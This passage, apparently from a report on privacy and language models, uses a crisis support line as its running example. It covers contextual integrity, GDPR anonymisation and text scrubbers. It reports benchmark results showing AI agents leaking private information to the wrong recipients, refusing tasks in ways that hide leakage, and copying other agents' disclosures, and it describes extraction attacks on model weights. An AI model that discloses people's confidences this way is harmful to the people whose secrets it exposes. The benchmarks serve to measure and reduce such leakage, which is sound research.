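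Nissenbaum's main example is medicine. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of medicine, even if people never agree whether a patient's interest in secrecy outweighs an employer's interest in hiring healthy staff. The same reasoning can also support disclosing a patient's information, for example when doctors have to report an infectious disease to public health officials.

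Publishing the secrets of callers to the support line would probably fail the test. Researchers would gain and callers would lose, and people in a crisis are in a poor position to negotiate terms. More importantly, people who expected their words to become public would hold back or not make contact, and the line exists to help them. A different flow, such as access for vetted researchers bound to confidentiality, might still pass if it improved the service without driving callers away.

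### Why secrets have no clear edges

Brown and colleagues apply the theory to language models. They argue that to preserve privacy, a model must reveal secrets only in the right contexts and to the right people. Building such a model requires knowing in which contexts a secret may be shared, which information belongs to the secret, and who already knows it. They think all three are hard to determine from text.

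The same words can be private in one context and harmless in another, and the text often doesn't contain the facts needed to tell which. A phone number is sensitive if it belongs to a private individual but not if it is a company's switchboard. A counsellor may pass on what a caller says only if the caller is in danger.

Secrets are also hard to spot. An e-mail address can appear as "first initial last name at gmail dot com", and "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" doesn't name Alice. Her secret includes Bob's question about custody, and may also include a message months later that calls her single. Recognising these connections requires knowledge about both marriage and Alice. Secrets are even harder to identify because what is secret can change over time. The Panama Papers findings were secret until the journalists published them, but the names of their sources must stay secret indefinitely.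 A model trained once on a fixed dataset can't adapt to such changes.

The group of insiders has no fixed size either, and there is no number of insiders at which a secret stops being secret. One person may tell a secret to two friends, another may tell one to a support forum, and a company may give its credit card number to more than a hundred employees. Some groups exist to discuss people who are not members. For example, people form networks to warn each other privately about someone's behaviour.

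People handle this by using judgement. They remember secrets, especially surprising ones, and choose not to repeat them. Brown and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described ordinary conversation as following maxims such as saying only what is relevant and only as much as the situation calls for. Most technical work on privacy instead tries to make the model forget. This is a weakness in the memorisation view, because a model could remember Alice's secret and never reveal it to the wrong person.

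Memorisation can still be harmful even if a model has good judgement about what to disclose. A human volunteer who knows a secret can refuse to discuss it, but an outsider who has a model's weights can bypass any refusal. Making the model forget the secret would protect it even from that outsider.

### Text intended for the public

Brown and colleagues conclude that models should train only on text that people explicitly produced for public use, not on text that is merely accessible. The web contains leaked and subpoenaed e-mails, posts that somebody made public by accident, and home addresses published to harass people. Authors also delete or correct what they wrote, but a model trained on the earlier version may preserve it. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them deliberately, but for people interested in a software project.

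The rule of training only on text meant for the public makes sense in Nissenbaum's terms, because if everyone concerned wanted the whole world to read a text, no recipient can be the wrong one. But the rule needs a sharp line between public and other text, and Nissenbaum rejects dividing information into public and private. The author's intention is also not enough. Someone who posts a stranger's address wants as many readers as possible, and the text seldom records what the stranger wanted. And a person who wants others to read a text may not want a company to train a model on it.

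Sorting the web by this rule is therefore easy only in clear cases. An encyclopedia article passes and a private search history fails, but a blog post about the writer's family could pass or fail. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that suitable text remains difficult to separate from the rest. Applied strictly, the rule would probably exclude much of the text that developers now use for pretraining.

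The rule works much better for archives that are plainly private. Under it, the support-line operator must not train a public model on the messages, and so doesn't need to find the secrets in them. Brown and colleagues suggest one exception, in which a model trained on public text could learn further from a user's own data if only that user can access the model. This wouldn't help the support line much, because its archive mixes the words of many callers, and even an internal model might reveal one caller's secret to another.

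### Who can consent for a shared secret?

Brown and colleagues doubt that individuals can give informed consent, because even specialists only partly understand how much a model will memorise. Several people also usually know the same secret. Brown and colleagues argue that the whole group is responsible for sharing or withholding it, so everyone in the group would have to agree.

For Alice's divorce, that group includes Bob and Charlie. It is odd that Charlie, who heard the news second-hand, has as much say as Alice, while her children have none if nobody has told them yet. Contextual integrity allows a more sensible answer, because consent is only one possible transmission principle and the norms of the context determine whose consent counts. On a support line, the consent that counts would normally be the caller's. But the operator would still have to recognise that Bob's message to Charlie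 is about Alice before asking for her consent.

Models might help to find such messages. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios in which one person shares information that concerns several people, such as a group photo or a contact list. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to more than one person. But seven scored below 74% at naming the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

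Even the good scores are weak evidence. The correct answer was always yes to the ownership question and always no to the appropriateness question, so a model that gave those answers regardless of the scenario would have scored perfectly. The models were also old, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

### Testing whether models respect context

Most tests of contextual integrity give a model some private information and a task, then check what it passes on. An early example is ConfAIde, which Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced in 2023. It gave models short invented situations and compared their answers with people's expectations. Hussain and colleagues cite its result that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately about 39% of the time.

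A model that answers questions about privacy correctly may still leak private information when it carries out a task. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, turned 493 descriptions of sensitive information flows into vignettes and then into tasks for agents, which are models that use software to carry out work. Hussain and colleagues report that PrivacyLens found that models' answers to questions did not reliably predict what they did when following instructions, and that leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions.

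Recent tests use realistic workspaces. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks involving a messenger, a calendar, a shopping list and other applications. Each task had items that the agent must share and items that it must not. A user might ask it to send a colleague the list of office supplies, for example, when the same list also contains personal purchases. The scenarios varied three things:

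- the information type, with private items displayed beside the requested ones
- the transmission principle, which a vague request such as "summarise my list" left open
- the recipient, with content that suited one reader and not another

The fifteen agents leaked something in 67.9% of cases on average, and twelve of them leaked in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases and included everything it should have in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of cases but leaked in 98.3%.

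A low leakage rate can also come from refusing to act. Goel and Gurevych correct for this by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks that the agent attempted:

engaged leakage = leakage / (1 − refusal rate)

One model leaked information in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them. Its engaged leakage, the rate among scenarios it did not refuse, was therefore 32.4% (0.188/0.581). Three simple countermeasures lowered engaged leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful, so part of the problem seems easy to fix.

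The largest of the recent tests is *AgentCIScope*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026). It has 936 tasks across eleven applications. In one, a recruiter asks an agent to send the hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background check that it found on the way. Guo and colleagues ran twelve combinations of a model and the software framework that operates it, five times per task. These are some of their results:

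| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that caused leaks. The differences between agents are more informative. The same model's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in one framework than in another, so testing the model alone can miss part of the risk.

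The type of information made an even bigger difference. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. This fits Brown and colleagues' argument that secrets without a fixed format are harder to recognise. The results suggest that an agent on the support line would be less likely to leak the caller's phone number than to reveal Alice's divorce.

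Training can improve or worsen these results. CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, gives a model an invented person's profile and a series of tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Each fact is appropriate to share in some tasks but not others. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the attributes at least once after 48 tasks. An earlier training method reduced this to 21%, and the paper's new method kept it below 5%.

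*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning that seems harmless can have the opposite effect. A model fine-tuned to be helpful may needlessly mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An operator who fine-tunes a careful model on an archive can't assume that it will stay careful.

Longer interactions create more opportunities for mistakes. In the simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), model-driven characters shared information when it was needed with people entitled to it, but also shared it with people who were not. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that existing privacy benchmarks test each agent on one task at a time, although a real assistant carries out many tasks in changing surroundings.

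### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has largely used the term "contextual integrity" for other ideas of privacy. They judged nine works, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, against four principles taken from Nissenbaum's account. Seven specified all five parameters, but only one, the benchmark CI-Bench, treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. None used real social norms as its standard or tested whether a norm was legitimate.

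Some of the nine works equate privacy with secrecy. One counts how many names and places a model reveals, regardless of who receives them. Others equate privacy with data minimisation, the principle of sharing no more than a task requires, and two check compliance with laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy act. But a lawful act can still breach a norm, as in Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's example of photographing a stranger on a train.

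They also reject opinion surveys as a substitute for norms. Patients might say that doctors should never report their illness to the authorities, yet such reporting can serve the purposes of health care. In CI-Bench, some of the researchers themselves judged the flows. Models may also change their answers when a question is reworded or its options are reordered, and none of the nine works controlled for both effects.

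Suppose a caller to the support line is in immediate danger and a model refuses to tell the emergency services where they are. The model would do well on a test of secrecy, but it would have failed the caller and the purpose of the line.

Newer benchmarks address only part of this criticism. Guo and colleagues specify who must not receive each piece of information, and they check every case against the text of a law or policy. They also have a model judge each case in three roles, as someone strict, pragmatic or unconcerned about privacy, and keep the case only if all three judge disclosure to be wrong. That makes the cases fairly uncontroversial. But three roles played by one model cannot stand in for the judgment of a community, the protected information comes from a fixed list of sensitive types, and the method does not test whether the law itself is legitimate.

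*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) accepts that norms are subjective and change over time, so encoding them completely may be impossible, but argues that even partial adherence to them can make agents more trustworthy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that such work remains useful if researchers describe it as inspired by contextual integrity and don't claim that it preserves privacy in the theory's sense.

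Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) agree with the critics in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. They studied the privacy of what users type into chatbots, not of training data, and call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for such tools. They observe that many attempts to apply it end up deleting words from a fixed list.

The critics are right that passing one of these tests shows only that an agent followed certain rules about sensitive data, not that it respects the norms of every setting it works in. A bad score is more conclusive, because almost anyone, whatever their theory of privacy, would object to an agent that sends a confidential background check to somebody who didn't ask for it and shouldn't have it.

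### Objections to the theory

Norms can be unjust, and they can also adapt to bad practices. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that once posting photos online is normal, the theory can't count it as a violation, even if new software can turn those photos into fake pornography. It cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who calls the theory inherently conservative.

This objection is too strong. Using a photo to make pornography is a different flow from showing it to friends, and the legitimacy test exists to challenge established practices. Nissenbaum does favour existing norms by default, because she sees them as settled compromises between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since the powerful often decide which practices become established. She replies that careful analysis is as likely as any other method to expose such cases. This is more a hope than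 an argument, and people who disagree about the purpose of a support line will also disagree about the result of the analysis.

Norms also differ between groups. The scenarios in *Say Something Else* (2026), for instance, rest on American norms and may not suit other cultures. Some new settings have no settled norms yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a debate over whether to revise, supplement or abandon the theory, now that agents act in several contexts at once and help to shape the norms there. *Got a Secret?* (2026) offers some evidence of this influence, reporting that agents became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs.

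The theory also provides no numerical guarantee. It has no equivalent of ε, so an operator can't calculate how much a reader could learn from 10,000 synthetic messages. Computer scientists have made parts of the theory exact. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), Barth and colleagues expressed norms from legislation in a formal logic. A program could then check whether an item may go to a given recipient, but only if someone has supplied the norms and labelled the item.

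Inference is a problem for the theory more generally. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. A guest then greets the priest and says he was the first to confess to him. Neither remark identifies the murderer, but together they do. She believes the theory can deal with such cases by asking whether the norms for the original facts are adequate for what people infer from them. She finds raw data, such as mouse clicks or location signals, harder because norms apply to information with a recognisable meaning. The weights of a language model present a similar difficulty. They may hold Alice's secret, but no single weight represents "marital status", so it is unclear which norm governs publishing them.

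The most serious difficulty for language models is that most of the context is missing from the text. The benchmarks supply it in the task or in files that the agent can open, but a model trained on the support-line archive usually gets the text without a reliable record of who was speaking, in what role, or what they had promised. When the model later writes messages for publication, anyone could read them, so good judgement about recipients is of little use. The operator has to decide before training what goes into the archive and who will get the result.

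### Contextual integrity on the support line

A model that reproduces the disclaimer word for word breaches no norm, because the disclaimer contains no personal information and is meant for as many readers as possible.

The caller left the phone number so that a volunteer could call back. Publishing it would give it to strangers for other purposes, which is a clear breach even if the number appears only once in 10,000 synthetic messages. Repeating a public clinic's number from a message would be fine, but a copying test would give the same result for both numbers.

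This view is strongest in the case of Alice's divorce. If the model revealed the divorce, it would breach her privacy whether it copied her message, rephrased it or inferred the fact from Bob's reply, and whether three messages mention it or thirty. Bob may already have breached her privacy by telling Charlie, depending on why he did so. But the theory doesn't show the operator how to find the secret in the archive or measure how likely the model is to reveal it.

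The line received the rare diagnosis in confidence. A synthetic message with the same age, town and illness would reveal it to the patient's neighbours, who might recognise the patient at once. A researcher in another country might learn only that someone has the disease. The breach is therefore clearest when readers can identify the patient.

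## Privacy as nobody being identifiable

Data protection law makes identification the test of privacy. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulation doesn't apply to any other information, which it treats as anonymous. In this sense, the support line's synthetic corpus preserves privacy if no reader can work out which real person a message is about. Organisations that scrub text, removing names, phone numbers and similar details before using it, usually have the same aim.

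This view is clear about whom it protects. The GDPR gives rights to anyone the data could identify, whoever wrote it. Differential privacy protects records, but a secret may concern someone who has no record in the data. Public authorities can also enforce this standard, and courts have ruled on hard cases, whereas no authority enforces contextual integrity as such. Finally, once nobody can identify the callers, researchers anywhere can read, copy and reanalyse the messages without asking each caller for permission.

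### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an e-mail address, points to one person on its own, while indirect identifiers do so only in combination. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives the example of a street on live camera in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people there are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so the combination identifies that person, at least to someone watching the street.

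According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. An advertising company that recognises a visitor by their combination of browser, screen size and time zone has identified the visitor, even if it never learns their name.

The information must also relate to the person, through its content, its purpose or its effect. Bob's question about custody relates to Alice through its content, although it doesn't name her. Taxi location data collected to plan routes can relate to the drivers through its effect, because it shows when they take breaks.

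### How a scrubber works

The simplest scrubbers search for fixed patterns, such as ten digits in a row. Newer ones use language models to judge from the surrounding words whether a number is a phone number and whether it belongs to a private person. In April, OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on a laptop. OpenAI first trained it to predict text, then replaced its last layer so that it labels tokens instead of writing new ones.

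It recognises eight categories: names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole text at once, using words both before and after each token.
2. It gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. Every category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an identifier and for an identifier of one token, and the last label means "nothing to remove".
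3. A search finds the most probable sequence of labels that makes sense as a whole. The end of a phone number, for example, can't appear without a beginning.
4. Other software deletes the marked passages or replaces them with placeholders or invented details.

Users can adjust the search to mark more text, which catches more identifiers but also removes more harmless words.

The support-line operator should scrub the archive before fine-tuning, not just the synthetic messages afterwards. If the scrubber removes the caller's phone number before training, the model can't memorise it from the archive, and even someone with the weights can't extract it. An output filter, by contrast, leaves the number in the model.

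### How much it finds

Recall is the share of identifying text that the scrubber finds, and precision is the share of the text it marks that really is identifying. OpenAI measured both in tokens:

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, with corrected labels | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Medical and legal questions, before fine-tuning | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same questions, after fine-tuning on 10% of the available training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |

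The benchmark corrections made little difference to recall, which was 98.0% without them. Precision on the medical and legal questions was poor partly because the dataset counts only the details of the person asking as identifying, so the scrubber loses points when it marks somebody else's name. On the support line, where callers talk about their families, marking those names would be right. The low recall on the medical and legal questions is more worrying, though OpenAI attributes some of it to unusual account numbers.

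Even a small error rate can leave many identifiers in a large archive. Suppose the 10,000 messages contain 2,000 identifiers, and the scrubber misses whole identifiers at the same rate as tokens. It would miss 38 of them at a recall of 98.1% and 410 at a recall of 79.5%. An operator who fine-tunes the scrubber on a few hand-labelled messages could expect the number missed to be closer to 38 than to 410, but not zero.

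Recall also depends on how people write. In OpenAI's tests on short invented examples, the scrubber found 91.9% of phone-number text when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the number, 57.4% when the phrase came after it, and 31.8% when the number stood alone. On a text line, a volunteer may ask for a number and receive a message containing only ten digits. If the operator scrubs each message separately, the scrubber won't have the volunteer's question as context. In another test, recall was 67.4% when the examples spelled out digits as words.

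OpenAI states that the tool is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and recommends keeping human reviewers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

### A patient without a name

The rare diagnosis is harder to protect, because the caller's message contains no name to remove. None of Privacy Filter's categories covers illness. Its date category includes dates and years of birth but doesn't list ages. The filter might remove the town as an address, but it found only 41.4% of address text in the short invented examples, even when a helpful phrase came before the address.

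Suppose the town has 8,000 inhabitants, 1% of them are the caller's age and the illness affects one person in 100,000. The expected number of other people in the town who match is

8,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0008

Anyone in the town who fits the description is therefore almost certainly the caller. If the scrubber removes the town, readers have to consider the whole country. In a country of 60 million people, about six would match. One more detail, such as the patient's job, could reduce the six to one.

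*OC v Commission* concerned a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about suspected fraud in a research project. The release didn't name the scientist involved, but it described her nationality, her profession and the grant, and a journalist worked out who she was. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that these details could make her identifiable. The EDPB concludes from the case that an author writing for journalists has to consider what investigative journalists can find out, not just what an average reader can.

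Small errors in the details offer limited protection. The EDPB warns that it is difficult to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent a match, and cites a 2008 study by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of film ratings that Netflix had published without subscribers' names. For 99% of records, an attacker could identify which one belonged to a subscriber by knowing eight of that person's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and the dates to within two weeks. Ratings are easier to compare than messages, but the result suggests that an operator cannot rely on a model to protect patients by changing an age by a year or two.

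Deleting every unusual detail would protect the patient better but would hinder research. A researcher studying how people with rare illnesses use the line, for example, needs to know which illnesses they have.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Almost any text could identify somebody to a reader with unlimited time and information. Recital 26, in the GDPR's introductory text, sets a more practical limit by referring to "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it can be above zero.

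The EDPB interprets "means" broadly, to include reading the text, searching the web, running a complicated analysis and hiring an expert to do it. A means may fall outside the test if it is impossible, takes disproportionate time, money or labour, or breaks the law. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but this assumption can be rebutted by evidence, such as evidence that nobody enforces a ban or that intruders have broken into similar systems. A promise in a contract is weaker than a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it.

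The operator also has to consider who might read the messages. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the possible readers, who may have little technical skill but know a lot about the person. It warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify a caller, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

The EDPB expects AI agents to make scattered information easier to find and combine. So a corpus that is anonymous when the operator publishes it may become personal data later, and the operator can't recall the copies.

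### Singling out, linking and inference

In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, proposed testing whether data is anonymous by checking whether anyone can single out a person by isolating their record, link records about the same person, or infer something about a person from the data. The EDPB's draft refines these tests into three criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous, but further analysis may show that data failing one is still anonymous.

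Data meets the first criterion, No Record Isolation, if no combination of details in it is unique to one individual. A table with three columns might pass, but ordinary messages contain so many details that nearly every caller's record would fail. The operator would then have to check whether the unique details point to an actual person. For example, "I dropped my toast on the cat this morning" may be unique in the archive without helping anyone find the caller.

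No Linkage is about whether data can be matched with other data about the same person. The age, town and illness would fail this test if a local newspaper had written about a patient with the same details. Answers to an opinion survey are more likely to pass if they include no demographic details and nobody recorded them elsewhere.

No Inference is the criterion most relevant to language models. It forbids only inferences that are both specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one is also liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. The EDPB gives "Green is a popular colour" as a harmless example. A reader might infer that someone named Connor likes green, but that doesn't make the statement personal data about Connor.

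When nobody can trace how a reader or program reached an inference, the EDPB suggests a comparison. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything about John Smith, and A the process that produces the published version. If someone can infer a fact about John Smith equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference comes from the wider population rather than from his data. If they can infer it only from A(D), the published data relates to him.

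The EDPB's comparison resembles those in counterfactual memorisation and differential privacy, but it leaves out everything about the person, not just one record or what the person wrote. For Alice, that includes Bob's reply and his message to Charlie. It therefore suits her case better than user-level differential privacy does, but the operator first has to find every message about her, which is the difficulty Brown and colleagues described. The EDPB also doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable, as it has no equivalent of ε.

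A dataset can also fail the criterion by allowing membership inference. In the EDPB's example, a supposedly anonymous dataset reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club. But an attack counts only if the attacker can tell when it has worked. Someone who infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one right, without knowing which one, hasn't identified anybody. An attack that identified only a few people with certainty would count, because the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it.

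Under this approach, anonymous data can still lead to worse treatment for a real person, and this gap is deliberate. In another example from the same source, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses the pattern to assess a new applicant. The records can remain anonymous because the applicant was never in them. Other rules may apply to the bank's decision, but the test for anonymity doesn't prevent it.

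### Anonymous to one reader but not another

In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After intervening at the Spanish bank Banco Popular, it invited shareholders and creditors to comment and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It replaced the names with codes that only the SRB could match to people, which is called pseudonymisation. People complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

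The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell people about recipients, because that duty applies when an organisation collects their data, and the SRB knew who those people were at that point. As the EDPB explains, the court judged the duty from the SRB's perspective, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

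The law firm White & Case (2026) describes the ruling as more subjective than the court's earlier *Breyer* judgment, which led companies to treat large amounts of coded information as personal data. But *Breyer* also depended on whether the website operator had a realistic way to learn who its visitors were, so the two rulings differ less than this description may suggest.

Whether the support line's text is anonymous depends largely on who receives it. Suppose the operator replaces callers' names with codes and gives the archive to a university. If the university decides for itself how to use the archive and can't identify the callers, the text may be anonymous for the university. If it only analyses the archive on the operator's behalf, the EDPB judges the text from the operator's perspective, so it remains personal data for both. The text would also be personal data for an independent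 university that was likely to pass it to someone who could identify the callers.

Publication removes most of this flexibility. The operator can limit what one university may do with an archive, but it can't choose who downloads a file from the web, so the text has to be anonymous even to readers who know the callers.

### A definition still under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data. As White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual.

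The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also opposed giving the Commission the power to decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that the position would keep the present definition but add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. Under a compromise text from September, pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the individual, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized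 data rules in new digital package compromise*. This is close to what the court had decided in *EDPS v SRB*.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the Council from the other side. He argues that moving the substance from the statute to the recitals gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. This criticism has some merit, because "insignificant in reality" leaves regulators a lot of discretion. But a definition that depends on context requires such judgements wherever the wording appears.

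The European Parliament had not settled its position when the Council agreed its own, so negotiations between the two could not begin. The existing definition remains in force. The EDPB's guidelines are not final either, and public comments close on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

The operator may want to publish the model as well as its messages. If the weights contain personal data, publishing them discloses that data, and callers might have a right to make the operator delete it. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR applies to the training and to the model's outputs, but not to the weights themselves.

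Hamburg's data protection authority argued for the second position in a 2024 discussion paper. A model breaks text into tokens and stores numbers, called weights, that describe how tokens relate to each other. No token or weight refers to a person the way a name or customer number does. The authority accepted that models can output personal data, but it didn't regard this as proof that the data is stored in them. It also thought that extraction attacks could take disproportionate effort. In its view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

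The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, published that December. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to satisfy two conditions:

- The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

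Both conditions take account of all the means reasonably likely to be used. Under the opinion, authorities should decide case by case, using evidence such as the developer's documentation and tests of the model against known attacks.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that also lobbies for lighter data protection rules, agrees with Hamburg about the nature of models. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, it argues that a database holds entries that someone can look up, while a model holds probabilities from which it usually composes new text. ICLE says regulators who treat models as databases will impose rules that don't fit the technology. It adds that models rarely reproduce training text, and do so mostly when the text has many copies. A model that outputs "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" may just be combining a common name, a common profession and a big city.

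A database is a poor analogy for a language model. Nobody can open a file of weights and find Alice's row, and deleting her message from the archive doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. A model's false statement about a person doesn't show that the model has stored anything about them, though it may cause other harm.

But information doesn't have to be in rows to be recoverable. An encrypted file contains nothing that looks like a name, yet the EDPB distinguishes encryption from anonymisation because someone may be able to reverse it. The argument from tokens has a similar weakness, since a printed letter can identify its author even though no single character in it does. If a prompt makes the model output a caller's real phone number, and models trained without the message can't produce it, the number must be encoded in the weights in some form.

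ICLE also claims more than its figures support. It reports that the attack on GPT-2 found 604 verbatim passages in more than 600,000 generated texts, a rate of about 0.1%. But Carlini and colleagues checked only 1,800 of those texts, so the true rate could be higher. ICLE also groups phone numbers with predictable text that models reproduce easily, although the digits are nearly impossible to guess.

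More importantly, a low average rate doesn't establish whether a particular model is anonymous. Average rates for web text are weak evidence about a model fine-tuned with several passes over 10,000 crisis messages. And if the EDPB's rule for datasets also applies to models, one recoverable caller would make the whole file of weights personal data, which would be a demanding standard for a large model. Hamburg's position would be much easier to apply, but under it a model that leaks phone numbers would have the same status as one that doesn't.

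The EDPB's approach fits the technical evidence better because it depends on what someone can get out of the model, but it gives no number for "insignificant". The support-line model in the running example produces the caller's phone number about one time in three when prompted with the right words, so it would fail under any sensible threshold. If differential privacy reduced that chance to one in 25,000 per attempt, regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a determined attacker with thousands of attempts still had a realistic chance of getting the number. The EDPB's opinion and its later guidelines leave that judgement to each case.

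Training on personal data does not become lawful just because the resulting model is anonymous. The EDPB points out that anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so it needs a legal basis. Using health data, which a crisis line will hold, also requires one of the GDPR's special exemptions.

### Where the law exempts synthetic data

*Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) describes a trend in American law towards treating synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers, and cites Utah's 2024 legislation as an example. On their reading, such laws don't require anyone to check what a reader could infer from the data.

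European law has no such category. The EDPB regards both synthetic data and AI models as summaries of patterns in the original data, and considers that someone who queries them with additional information may learn something new about a particular person. A synthetic message with the patient's age, town and illness contains no direct identifier, so it could pass the American test as Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung describe it. It could still be personal data in Europe, because neighbours could recognise the patient.

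The simpler rule is easier to follow. An operator can run a scrubber over the synthetic corpus, have someone read the doubtful passages and know before publication whether it has complied. Under the European test, the operator has to consider who might read the corpus, what those people already know and what software they might have in five years. Small organisations may decide not to publish anything, which benefits nobody. But the simpler rule offers the least protection to people with unusual lives, since ordinary details are enough to identify them. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung also criticise the European system, which rejects blanket claims of anonymity but rarely requires developers to attack their own data or quantify the risk.

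American federal law also differs in that protection depends on who holds the data. ICLE explains that the health privacy law HIPAA covers health-care providers, insurers and certain firms that work with them, but not everyone who handles information about illness. A volunteer support line might not be covered, in which case HIPAA could protect a message in a doctor's files but not the same message in the support line's archive.

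### Identifiability on the support line

The disclaimer relates to nobody, so it is anonymous however many times the model copies it.

The phone number is the clearest breach. The EDPB lists phone numbers among the details that make a dataset obviously not anonymous. A scrubber has a category for them, but whether it finds this one depends on how the caller wrote it. A made-up number that happens to belong to a stranger reveals nothing about a caller, though the stranger may still get unwanted calls.

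The law also protects the patient with the rare diagnosis, whether the model copies the message or rewrites it completely. Operators usually try to meet the legal test by removing names and numbers from the archive. An operator who removes every one could still publish a message that the patient's neighbours recognise, and one such message would prevent the operator from calling the corpus anonymous.

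Alice's divorce is harder to judge. A synthetic message about a woman called Alice who is leaving her husband could be about thousands of people, so for most readers it identifies nobody. If it also mentions her town and three children, her colleagues may recognise her and learn about the divorce before she has told them. Replacing her name would help, but less than removing the other details. Anonymising the published text would not address the confidence Bob may already have broken by writing to Charlie, because both volunteers know who Alice is.

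## Whether memorisation and leakage of personal information coincide

The support-line model can reproduce the memorised disclaimer without harming anyone, and it can reveal Alice's divorce without having memorised her message. An operator who prevents memorisation has solved most of the privacy problem if such mismatches are rare, but if they are common, a model could pass every memorisation test and still expose callers.

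| | Personal | Not personal |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The caller's phone number | The disclaimer |
| Not memorised | Alice's divorce, inferred from a question about custody | An invented caller who can't sleep before an exam |

The rare diagnosis is the same kind of case as the phone number if the model took the age, town and illness from the patient's message, even if it reworded every sentence.

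### Memorised and personal

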